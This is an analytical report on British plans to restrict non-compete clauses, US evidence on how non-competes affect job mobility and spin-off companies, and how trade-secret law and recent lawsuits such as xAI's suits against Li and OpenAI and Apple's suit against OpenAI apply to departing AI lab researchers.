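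Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded ten days later, on 9 October, in his *PM speech at the Innovation Nation Summit* (Burnham, 2026) in Manchester. He set the goal of making Britain the world's leading innovation nation and said the use of non-competes had "gone too far". *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) quotes the official transcript, in which Burnham promised to legislate so that non-competes "will no longer be a barrier to hiring" for promising start-ups and growing firms. He also promised that workers in the "everyday economy" would be able to change jobs, and that the government would "bring forward options to address the wider use of restrictive practices". He did not specify the law's scope or timetable.

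Some headlines went further than the speech. Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) announced a ban. Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* described a plan to "restrict" their use, which is closer to the speech. *Non-compete clauses which 'trap' workers to be prevented under new law* (James, 2026), a Press Association report, said the law would prevent clauses that create barriers for start-ups looking to hire.

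Burnham promised a result but did not say how he would achieve it. A ban would work, but so might a short cap on the length of non-competes, or an exemption for people who leave to join a young company. He said that innovators should be able to "start their own without constraint", which suggests that the law should help founders as well as recruits. On the day of the speech, a London barristers' chambers published *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026), which concluded that the government clearly intended to act but that nobody yet knew what it would do.

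The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would also look at long notice periods, according to *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026). Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reports that the Budget in late October gave employers little further information about the promise. Any of the options needs an act of Parliament, and judges will keep applying the existing test until one takes effect.

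### The City's objections and the garden-leave problem

The strongest opposition comes from finance. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses* reports that some leading hedge funds keep portfolio managers out of the market for 18 months to two years, and analysts for about a year. The industry argues that these terms protect intellectual property, client relationships and the money firms spend on developing staff. Jiří Król, of a trade body for hedge funds and private equity, said the government risked "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" to help the technology sector.

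TheCityUK, which represents large financial firms, had raised its objections during the consultation. Its *Long term competitiveness* (2026) supported the government's aims of a more dynamic labour market and more innovation, but warned that the reforms could undermine those aims. A 2019 study cited by the Department for Business and Trade gives this worry some support. It linked average enforcement of non-competes to 14% more training in new or better skills than no enforcement. In Britain, however, the CMA found only a slight link between non-competes and formal on-the-job training, and none with other kinds of training.

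TheCityUK also warned against a single rule for every industry. A law that exempted finance from limits on non-competes would address much of this opposition and could still help people found AI labs. Lawmakers would then have to decide how the exemption should apply to trading firms that employ machine-learning researchers.

Employers already have alternatives to non-competes. City firms expected non-competes to lose force even before Burnham spoke, according to *City leaders weigh employment policy alternatives to non-competes* (Ward-Brennan, 2026). In October, Ward-Brennan argued in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (2026) that firms would use more garden leave instead. The CMA cites a 2021 survey in which 62% of businesses with non-competes also used garden leave, other restrictions on leavers, or both, so many would only have to lengthen existing terms.

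Switching from non-competes to longer notice periods might make little noticeable difference to a researcher at DeepMind. Someone who now has three months' notice and a nine-month non-compete, both paid, could have twelve months' notice under a new contract. Their new lab would start no earlier, and they would remain an employee for longer, with duties of loyalty that limit preparations for a rival.

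Garden leave has limits too. The employer has to keep paying the employee, which is a much heavier burden for a start-up than for Google. Long notice periods usually bind both sides, so a company that dismisses someone may owe a year's salary. Judges can also cut garden leave short. In *GFI v Eaglestone* (1994), a judge held a broker to 13 weeks of a 20-week notice period. An employer also can't lengthen notice in an existing contract without the employee's agreement, so a ban on non-competes would free at least some current staff before companies could get new terms signed.

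The Department for Business and Trade also expects other responses, such as employers withdrawing deferred pay from people who join a competitor. A ban on non-competes alone would therefore probably shorten the wait for some founders and replace it with a financial penalty for others. The founders who wrote the open letter seem right that the law must also cover notice and garden leave to bring London close to California.

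### Departures from DeepMind

People leave DeepMind despite these terms. An August 2026 analysis by Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI researchers' careers, pointed to continuing staff losses. Inherent's founders are among those who left.

Such evidence rules out the idea that DeepMind's contracts keep everyone in place, but it cannot show how many more people would have left without them. If 70 researchers left in a year and 100 would have left under California's rules, the contracts held back 30, but a count of departures includes only the 70. A better test would compare similar researchers with and without a non-compete, or the same lab's offices in London and California. Even that comparison would need care, because DeepMind may give the strictest terms to the researchers rivals most want to hire.

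Career data also has a time lag. Someone who resigned in the summer of 2025 and waited a year would not appear at a new employer until the summer of 2026, so a wave of departures may reflect decisions made long before. DeepMind's losses also include moves to Microsoft or OpenAI, which create no new lab. The relevant numbers for the founding of rivals are how many groups left to start something, how long they waited, and how many gave up during the wait. The people who gave up are the hardest to find because many never resigned.

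### The United States outside California

The whole United States briefly looked likely to adopt something like California's rule. In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule that banned almost all new non-competes. It also voided existing ones, except those of senior executives. The FTC expected the rule to lead to 8,500 more new businesses a year, an increase of 2.7%.

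Opponents of the FTC's ban on non-competes sued at once. Techdirt's *FTC Bans Non-Competes, Sparks Instant Lawsuit* (2024) welcomed the policy but doubted that the FTC had the authority to make such a rule. In August 2024, a federal judge in Texas held in *Ryan LLC v. FTC* that Congress had not given the FTC this power and that the rule was unreasonably broad. She set it aside nationwide two weeks before it was due to take effect.

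The FTC appealed, but it dropped the appeal in September 2025 under new leadership. It opened a public inquiry into non-competes and said it would pursue individual employers with abusive clauses. *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas* (Smith, 2026), an October 2026 interview with two economists, treats the rule as a past episode that revived an old debate. The rule would not have ended the kind of garden leave that DeepMind's staff describe, because the FTC did not count an agreement as a non-compete if the worker stayed employed on full pay.

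State law therefore decides what happens to staff outside California. Washington State matters because Microsoft has its headquarters there and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices in the Seattle area. Its law voids non-competes for employees who earn less than a threshold, which was $123,394.17 in 2025. Above that, a non-compete can be valid, but judges presume that a term longer than 18 months is unreasonable. Most researchers at frontier labs earn far more than the threshold, so the law gives them little protection. Legislators have also taken up House Bill 1155, which would ban non-competes entirely, so the threshold may not last.

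In 2005, Microsoft sued in Washington state over the one-year non-compete of Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and speech-recognition expert who had left to run Google's new research centre in China. Google asked a California court to declare the clause void there. The Washington judge let Lee recruit staff for the centre but barred him from technical work on search and speech until a trial. The companies settled that December. Google could afford to employ Lee while he waited, but a start-up built around his technical work might not have survived such an order.

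New York has no salary threshold and relies mostly on judge-made law. Under *BDO Seidman v. Hirshberg* (1999), a non-compete must go no further than the employer's legitimate interest requires, and must not impose undue hardship on the employee or harm the public. This is close to the English test. The legislature passed a ban in 2023, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it. In 2025 the state Senate passed a narrower bill that would still have allowed non-competes for people who earn at least $500,000 a year, a group that includes many senior AI researchers.

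In *EarthWeb v. Schlack* (1999), an internet company tried to hold a departing executive to a one-year non-compete. The New York judge refused to enforce it, partly because a year was too long in an industry that changed so fast. DeepMind's staff make the same complaint about AI. A researcher in New York could use this argument too, but would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether it still works.

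## Do non-competes reduce the number of spin-off companies?

Enforceable non-competes probably reduce the number of spin-offs that compete with their parent firms. Their effect on other new companies looks smaller, and economists still dispute it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where researchers can compare states with different rules, or the same state before and after a rule change.

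### Silicon Valley and Route 128

The debate began with *Regional Advantage* (1994), in which AnnaLee Saxenian compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, a belt of technology companies around Boston. Both were leading centres of electronics in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley later pulled ahead. She attributed this mostly to culture and organisation. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs often, talked to people at other companies and founded new ones, while Boston's large firms kept their staff and ideas to themselves.

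Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that this culture grew out of the law. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, so Californian engineers could take their experience to a rival or a start-up. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) quotes Gilson calling California's rule "the causal antecedent" of the state's fast-moving labour market. The CMA was still citing Gilson in 2026, when it advised the British government on non-competes, as evidence that the ban had contributed significantly to Silicon Valley's success.

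California adopted its rule in 1872, so the success of Silicon Valley cannot have caused it, which supports Gilson's argument. But the two regions also had different universities, investors, military contracts and products, and comparing two places cannot separate the effect of the law from everything else. A ban is also evidently not enough to fill a region with start-ups or to keep it that way. California had its ban for most of a century before Silicon Valley took off. Michigan banned non-competes in 1905, when car-making was growing rapidly, and still had the ban 80 years later, when Detroit was struggling.

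### Job changes in California, Michigan and Hawaii

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) used a monthly government survey of households to study job changes in the 20 largest metropolitan areas. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed employers about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests a statewide cause, such as the law, rather than a purely local culture.

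Outside computing, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, even though the ban covers every industry. Fallick and co-authors suggested that job-hopping is most beneficial in computing, where firms make separate components that fit together and an engineer's skills transfer easily. They also cautioned that they had "no direct evidence" that the law caused the difference, according to *Non-compete Agreements*, a review by Marx and Fleming.

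Michigan offered something closer to an experiment. In March 1985, a reform of the state's competition law repealed the statute that contained the ban on non-competes. The legislature seems to have lifted the ban by accident. More than 20 pages of legislative analysis do not mention non-competes, and a Michigan lawyer later recalled that "we were not even thinking about noncompete language". Lawyers soon noticed the change and told their clients. Two years later, the legislature adopted a reasonableness test for non-competes instead of restoring the ban.

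The accident is useful because lawmakers usually change a rule for a reason, such as lobbying by employers who are already losing staff. That makes it hard to tell whether the new rule or the original problem caused what happened next.

Marx and colleagues followed 98,468 inventors who, before the repeal, had patented in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a job change when two successive patents by the same person belonged to different companies, then checked whether inventors in Michigan became less mobile relative to those in the other states. In the 2008 draft, the rate of job changes among inventors outside the car industry fell by 19.8% relative to the other states. The published analysis put the relative drop at 8.1%, according to Marx and Fleming. The size of the drop evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the comparison.

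Job changes in Michigan levelled off rather than fell, while they kept rising in other states. The result therefore depends on the assumption that Michigan would otherwise have followed those states. The car industry's troubles are the obvious reason to doubt this, but Marx and colleagues found that the estimated effect grew stronger once they accounted for car firms.

In Michigan, inventors with highly specialised skills were twice as likely to stay with their employers after the repeal. Those who changed jobs became considerably more likely to join large firms, perhaps because a large firm can credibly promise to pay for a legal defence. Enforceable non-competes may therefore steer people who leave towards established companies.

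Hawaii did the opposite in 2015 and banned non-competes for employees of technology businesses. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that the ban raised job mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. That fits the results from Michigan, but Hawaii has a small technology sector, and the study did not measure the founding of firms.

### From job changes to new firms

People can change jobs more often without founding anything. Samila and Sorenson (2011) addressed the question more directly by studying what venture capital produces under different non-compete rules. Venture capital tends to flow to places that already have promising start-ups, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore used changes in funding that had little to do with local conditions. When university endowments earn high returns, they invest more in venture funds, and regions that already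 have many such investors receive more capital.

The extra money led to more patents, new businesses and jobs in states that restricted non-competes than in states that enforced them, even with California excluded. This design accounts well for why the money arrived, but the states also differed in ways besides their non-compete law, and some of those differences could affect what the money achieved.

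*The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers 2024) used LinkedIn career histories to compare states before and after changes in non-compete law. Most of the changes came from state supreme court rulings (Jeffers, 2018 draft), so they were less likely to be a response to local business trends. After enforcement became stricter, fewer people left their employers, especially in jobs that depend on specialised knowledge. Fewer new firms appeared in the same sectors.

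*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) is the broadest study of law changes, covering all 50 states from 1991 to 2014. An average-sized tightening of the law reduced job changes among inventors by 3.5% and the number of new businesses in innovative industries by 3.1%. Jobs created at new businesses fell by 7.0%, which suggests that the start-ups that did form also had trouble hiring. The average legal change was modest, at 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a complete ban could have a larger effect.

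Another study of Michigan, by Gerald Carlino for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, instead found "little support" for the view that enforcement reduces the entry of new firms, according to Today's General Counsel's *Enforcing Noncompetes Creates Startup Jobs, Study Concludes* (2023). But Carlino counted new firms of every kind, and non-competes mainly threaten founders whose spin-offs compete with a former employer. If, for example, such spin-offs make up 8% of new firms and their number drops by a fifth, the total falls by only 1.6%, which a study of one state could easily miss.

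### Fewer spin-offs, but slightly larger ones

*Screening Spinouts?* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2018) separated spin-offs from other new firms, using government employment records on 5.5 million firms founded between 1990 and 2008 in 30 states. Stricter enforcement of non-competes was associated with fewer spin-offs in the parent firm's own industry, but those that formed tended to start larger and were more likely to survive their first years. Other new firms were just as common under strict enforcement, but they were smaller and less likely to survive at first.

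The records do not label spin-offs, so the 2014 draft of *Enforcing Covenants Not to Compete* inferred them from the movement of staff. It looked for groups of fewer than 20 people who had moved from one employer to a new firm in the same state within a year. The group had to make up at least 75% of the new firm's staff and at most half of the old employer's. If both firms were in the same narrow industry category, the new one counted as a competing spin-off. About 8.4% of new firms met this definition.

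States with strict non-compete rules may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers needed a comparison group that the rules do not affect. They used law firms, because no American state enforces non-competes against lawyers. In other industries, they measured the gap between competing spin-offs and other new firms. They then subtracted the same gap among law firms and checked how the result varied with the strictness of each state's rules. This removes the effect of anything that influences all start-ups in a state equally, or all spin-offs equally.

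The table below gives the draft's estimates of the effects. The middle column shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in strictness, a common measure of how much states differ. The last column shows what the estimates imply if California adopted Florida's rules, which are among the strictest.

| Outcome for spin-offs in the parent's industry | One standard deviation stricter | California adopts Florida's rules |
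|---|---|---|
| New spin-offs as a share of all establishments | −0.13 percentage points | −0.62 percentage points |
| Staff at founding | +1.1% | +5.5% |
| Chance of surviving the first year | +0.12 percentage points | +0.6 percentage points |
| Chance of surviving the second year | +0.15 percentage points | +0.74 percentage points |

These spin-offs are rare, so even a small fall in entry removes a noticeable share of them. If new firms make up about a tenth of all establishments in a typical year, competing spin-offs make up about 0.84%, and a drop of 0.13 percentage points removes roughly 15% of them. On the same rough assumption, Florida's rules would eliminate nearly three-quarters of California's spin-offs. That figure is hard to believe, and it probably comes from extending a straight-line estimate to the far end of the scale, where California sits.

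The gains in quality are small by comparison. A spin-off that would have started with 20 people would start with 21 under Florida's rules. The survival advantage is half a percentage point in the first year and disappears by the third. This makes little difference when about 64% of spin-offs survive to age three, according to the Strategic Management Society's *SMJ Study Highlights How New Establishments of Parent Firms Outperform Spinouts*.

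### Do non-competes screen out weak founders?

Starr and colleagues interpret these results as screening. A non-compete makes founding a rival harder, so people with weaker ideas or fewer resources stay in their jobs, while those with the best prospects still start companies.

The 2014 draft expresses this in a short model. A founder with an idea and resources of quality θ starts a firm if

v(θ) − ρF > 0

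Here v(θ) is the value of the new firm, which rises with quality. The cost of a dispute over the non-compete is F, and the probability of having to pay it is ρ. Stricter enforcement raises ρ, which raises the minimum quality at which founding a firm is worthwhile.

A non-compete can raise the average quality of spin-offs by screening out weaker ones, even if it doesn't improve any of the firms that still form. Suppose five groups would found firms with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 people, an average of 8. If a non-compete deters the smallest group, the average rises to 9, although the other four firms are no larger.

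The founders' previous pay supports this interpretation. A one-standard-deviation increase in strictness was associated with 1.7% higher previous earnings among founders of competing spin-offs, relative to founders of other new firms. Spin-offs in strict states also tended to come from smaller parents, which are less able to afford a lawsuit. Which spin-offs get started therefore depends partly on the parent company, and strict rules may stop a good idea from a large company while allowing a mediocre one from a small company.

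Several other things could produce the same pattern:

- Employers in strict states may train their staff better, which would give them better founders. On its own this should lead to more spin-offs, so it cannot explain the fall in numbers, but it could explain part of the gain in size.
- Founders may change industry. Newswise's *Management Research from Syracuse University's Whitman School of Management Examines Non-Compete Agreements* reports that founders under strict enforcement tend to do this. In the draft, the estimated entry of other new firms rose by 0.074 points, more than half the fall in competing spin-offs. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but some of the missing spin-offs may simply have become other kinds of firm.
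- Founders may wait or move away. The study counts only groups who moved to a new firm within a year and stayed in the same state. Someone who sat out a two-year non-compete, or left Florida for California, would drop out of the count.
- Founders may prepare more carefully because they face a legal risk. In that case the non-compete improves some firms as well as deterring others.

A founder who avoids a non-compete by changing industry or moving to another state still starts a company, so non-competes probably affect spin-offs within a state more than they affect entrepreneurship nationwide.

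Baslandze and Vardishvili (2025), in *Born Different*, used different data and also found fewer spin-offs where non-competes were easier to enforce. They traced inventors through patents and classified a firm as a spin-off if someone on its first patents had previously patented elsewhere. By this measure, 18,012 firms, or 28% of new patenting firms between 1981 and 1999, were spin-offs. Each additional point on an index of non-compete enforcement was associated with roughly 3.5% fewer spin-offs per parent firm. The definition is loose, because an inventor on a start-up's first patents may not have founded it, but it focuses on technology companies, which resemble AI labs more than the average new business does.

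### The case for non-competes

Employers have a serious argument for non-competes. A company that pays for research or training risks an employee taking the results to a competitor. If it expects to lose people, it may invest less or tell them less. A non-compete gives it more confidence that it will benefit from what it spends. At an AI lab, managers who fear departures might restrict who can see the details of a training run, which would slow research and could also keep those details from safety staff.

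Non-competes probably do encourage some investment, though economists disagree about which kind. In Johnson and colleagues' study, an average tightening of the law raised research spending at publicly traded companies by 10.4% and left physical investment unchanged. Jeffers found more physical investment at established knowledge-intensive firms. In an earlier study, Mark Garmaise found less research spending where states enforced non-competes. He suggested that managers put less effort into developing their skills when they cannot easily take them elsewhere.

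Spin-offs also do some damage to the firms their founders leave. Baslandze and Vardishvili compared companies that lost an inventor to a spin-off with companies that lost one to an established firm. The first group's rate of innovation fell by about 8% relative to the second in the following year and took around five years to recover.

Johnson and colleagues found that the extra investment did not make up for the lost movement of people. Patents fell by 26.8% at the same public companies that spent more on research. Across whole states, patents weighted by how often later patents cite them fell by 16–18%, and the effect on start-ups was about twice as large as on other companies. Patenting also fell more in fields where inventors became less mobile, which fits the idea that people who change jobs spread useful knowledge.

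Johnson and colleagues tested whether companies were inventing just as much but patenting less because non-competes already protected their ideas. They looked at drugs and medical devices, where competitors can copy products easily and firms patent almost everything. Patents fell there too, though the result was statistically weaker. They also found almost no change in how many companies reported relying on trade secrets. An article in ProMarket adds that patents on production processes did not fall more than patents on products, as they should have if firms had switched to secrecy, because processes are easier to hide.

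Inventors moving to other states and patenting there cannot explain the whole decline. Johnson and colleagues found that fields of technology concentrated in states that tightened their laws produced fewer patents nationwide. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also found that enforcing non-competes reduced innovation, with the largest effect on the most novel patents and firms.

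Baslandze and Vardishvili built a model of the whole economy to weigh the benefits of spin-offs against the harm to their parent companies. In the model, abolishing non-competes raises annual growth by 0.10 percentage points. The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size, which depends on many assumptions about how firms compete. The evidence as a whole suggests that making it easier for employees to leave helps innovation overall, even though individual employers lose out.

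### What carries over to AI labs

Recent research suggests that AI workers' departures matter more than most. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used more than 460 million job records to follow AI workers between about 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested heavily in AI, and the benefit was two to three times as large as for ordinary information technology. This supports both sides of the argument over non-competes, because an AI spin-off gains more from its founders' experience and the old employer has more to lose. But the study covers companies that use AI across the economy and does not examine spin-offs or frontier labs specifically.

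Non-competes probably affect the founding of AI labs in the same direction as they affect other spin-offs, but the size of the effect may differ. A typical spin-off in Starr and colleagues' data is a small group of people who may need little more than an office and some customers. Frontier labs need far more capital, and removing the non-competes of people who could never raise it would not create any new labs.

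Founders who can raise enough money may be able to pay their old employer to release them from a non-compete. Marx and Fleming report that Nortel, a telecoms company, paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive so that he could become Nortel's chief executive. That would be a small expense for a lab that raises $2 billion. But the old employer can refuse, and a lab that considers a new rival dangerous has good reason to.

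Non-competes may deter researchers with rare skills more than the average employee. In Michigan, enforcing non-competes reduced job changes most among specialists, because the jobs that suited them were mostly at competitors. Someone whose main skill is training very large models is in the same position. A lab might also sue when its chief scientist leaves, even if it would ignore an ordinary engineer's departure.

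This could reverse the screening effect. Starr and colleagues note in their 2014 draft that if the risk of a lawsuit rose steeply enough with a founder's quality, non-competes would deter the best founders most. Their data did not show this across the economy. It seems more plausible in AI, where a few well-known people can attract staff and investors, and their employers know who they are.

Even if screening works as usual, it selects for founders with higher pay, more resources or smaller former employers, not for good judgement about safety. A group with sound objections to their lab's plans but no rich backer may stay at the lab.

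There are too few frontier labs to check these effects by counting. If ten groups would otherwise have founded frontier labs over some period, a 3.1% reduction would be about a third of one lab, and a 15% reduction would be one or two labs. One investor changing their mind could hide either effect.

California law has already largely removed the barrier that these studies describe. The studies are more relevant to London and Seattle, where a reform could still change what researchers may do. The Michigan evidence suggests that such a reform would also affect where people choose to work. After Michigan began enforcing non-competes, inventors became more likely to leave for states that did not, and the most productive inventors were especially likely to go. Researchers who hope to found a lab may already prefer a job in San Francisco to one in London, so counting the people who leave DeepMind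 may miss some of the spin-offs that London loses.

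## Can trade-secret law do the work of a non-compete?

A California lab that cannot enforce a non-compete can still sue someone who leaves to found a rival over trade secrets. A judge can order the founder to stop using stolen code, and even a weak suit uses up a new company's time and money. But California judges won't keep people out of a job merely because of what they know. Trade-secret law therefore replaces a non-compete only in part, and mostly against people who took files with them.

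### What the old employer has to prove

Almost every American state has a trade-secret statute based on the same model law, and since 2016 employers have also been able to sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. The tests are similar. The employer must show that the information was valuable because competitors didn't have it, that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the defendant misused it.

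*Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote for a suit between two AI companies, lists three forms of misuse under the federal Act. People misuse a trade secret if they acquire it when they know, or should know, that someone obtained it improperly, or if they disclose or use it without the owner's consent. An engineer who secretly copies a lab's code to a personal account may therefore be liable before doing any work for a competitor.

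Reasonable steps to protect a trade secret can include access controls, confidentiality training and exit procedures, all of which Apple lists in its suit against OpenAI, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans*. A lab weakens its case if it leaves former employees' accounts open, and no lab can claim methods it has published as trade secrets. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, warns in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that not all confidential information about a frontier model qualifies as a trade secret.

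If the employer wins, a judge can forbid further use of the secret and award damages for the employer's loss and the defendant's gain. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the federal Act allows additional damages of up to twice that amount. Stealing trade secrets can also be a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for an individual.

### Files, weights and memories

Researchers who leave a lab always take knowledge with them, and some of it may be secret.

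| What the person takes | Can it be a trade secret? | How easily can the old lab prove misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Yes, if the lab guarded them | Fairly easily, if access logs show the copying |
| Training code or private data | Yes | Fairly easily for the copying, less so for later use |
| A remembered result, such as the best mix of training data | Yes, if it is specific and unpublished | With difficulty, because there may be no trace |
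| Memories of experiments that failed | Sometimes | With great difficulty, because the person simply avoids repeating them |
| General skill and published methods | No | The old lab has no claim |

Memorising a secret is not a complete defence. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Washington Supreme Court held that former insurance salesmen could be liable for using client information they had memorised. But a court cannot make a researcher forget what they learned from watching fifty training runs fail, and that experience will give them better instincts about the next one.

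It is hard to prove that an AI lab used a trade secret, even when someone has copied files. If a salesman takes a customer list and his new company starts calling those customers, his old employer can see what happened. Tishler points out that outsiders can see much less of what went into a frontier model, and that even the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted they don't fully understand how their models work. The former employer would probably need the new lab's internal records to show that a stolen file had influenced a model, and it can get them only after persuading a judge that its suit is plausible.

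### Inevitable disclosure

Some employers argue that they shouldn't have to prove misuse. They say that if a former employee's new job is close enough to the old one, the employee cannot help using the old company's secrets, so a judge should bar them from the job. Lawyers call this argument inevitable disclosure.

The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its plans for sports drinks. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. When he accepted a job at Quaker, the maker of Gatorade, a judge barred him from starting for about five months, and a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the order. The judges thought Redmond would inevitably rely on PepsiCo's plans when he made decisions for Quaker. They also doubted he could be trusted, because he had misled PepsiCo about the move.

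The California Court of Appeal rejected the inevitable disclosure argument in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Whyte, a sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, moved to its competitor Kwikset. He too had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. The court refused to block the move. As Tishler explains, the judges thought inevitable disclosure would violate the state's policy by turning an employment agreement into a non-compete that the employee never had a chance to negotiate or even read.

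At an AI lab, the argument would apply to almost everyone with useful experience. The chief scientist who knows most about an unreleased model would be the easiest person to keep out of a new lab, even if they had taken no files and intended to keep every secret. California's ban on non-competes would do little to protect such people if *Whyte* had been decided the other way.

Courts elsewhere disagree about inevitable disclosure. Illinois courts accept it, while Maryland's highest court rejected it in 2004. In New York, the judge in *EarthWeb v. Schlack* refused to enforce a one-year non-compete and warned against using inevitable disclosure without evidence of actual misappropriation.

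The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act limits the argument that a departing employee will inevitably disclose a former employer's secrets, but doesn't clearly abolish it. A judge can stop "threatened" misuse, but can't "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". Any conditions on the new job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows". An order also can't conflict with a state law that protects people's freedom to practise their trade, such as California's section 16600. Some federal judges in Illinois have still accepted forms of the inevitable disclosure argument under the Act, so a founder in Chicago has less protection than one in San Francisco.

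### xAI's suits against Li and OpenAI

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of its stock, and that he later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets. xAI alleged that he took material including the source code behind its chatbot, Grok.

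Judge Lin issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September, without a trial on whether the allegations were true. The order barred Li from communicating about generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer had conceded an order was coming but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a potential criminal case. OpenAI withdrew its job offer after the order.

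The order affected Li much as a non-compete would, but it rested on evidence about files he had allegedly taken, and he could end it by getting rid of them. If Li had been a founder, a similar order could have kept him from discussing generative AI with his own company.

xAI sued OpenAI too, on 24 September 2025. It said that eight employees had left for OpenAI in quick succession, that some had taken code or other confidential material, and that OpenAI had encouraged the theft. OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), answered that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any of its secrets.

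Lin agreed with OpenAI. In her tentative views before the hearing, she noted that an OpenAI recruiter had exchanged encrypted messages with Li around the time Li was downloading files, but that nothing suggested the recruiter had asked him to download them. Another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code a month before he started at OpenAI, but xAI had no facts showing that he used it there. Lin wrote that if such allegations were enough, a company could face liability whenever a new hire had secretly taken something from an old employer.

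Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but let xAI amend it. xAI's lawyers had argued that they could find evidence of encouragement only once they could demand OpenAI's records, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. This is a difficulty for employers, since theft usually happens in private. But if suspicion were enough to open a competitor's records, companies could sue over almost any group departure. When xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

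xAI filed a new version that focused on Li, and Lin dismissed that too on 15 June 2026. Asking a new hire about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, she held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This time she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't file the same claims again, because any further attempt would be "futile", as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

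The rulings did not clear the engineers. Lin wrote in February that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of them, according to heise online's *No plausible claim*. xAI's early success against Li hurt its case against OpenAI because, as Tishler notes, Li never started work there and so couldn't have used the code on OpenAI's behalf.

These rulings probably help a new lab less than they helped OpenAI. A large company can plausibly say it didn't know what a recruit had on a personal laptop. If one of a lab's three founders takes code and uses it to build the lab's first model, the lab can hardly say it didn't know.

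### Apple's suit and OpenAI's countersuit

Apple's suit against OpenAI is a much bigger fight over departing staff, though it concerns consumer devices rather than AI models. On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, two former Apple employees and io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI had bought a year earlier, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. The former employees are Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple and helped launch io, and Chang Liu, an engineer.

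Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to obtain its product designs, manufacturing methods and supplier information. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple later said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information. OpenAI and the two men deny wrongdoing. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

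About 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters that hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those employees took documents and OpenAI was using them (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

OpenAI also blames Apple's own security. Chat logs in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires back at Apple's trade secret lawsuit with chat logs* show Apple employees asking Liu for help after he had left, and OpenAI says that former staff often keep access to Apple's systems. If Apple failed to cut off that access, it is harder for Apple to show that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets, though having access doesn't give former employees permission to take them.

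No court has yet decided whether anyone stole Apple's secrets. On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that at a hearing the next day he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using the disputed information, but called inspecting every device and system that held it a "huge ask".

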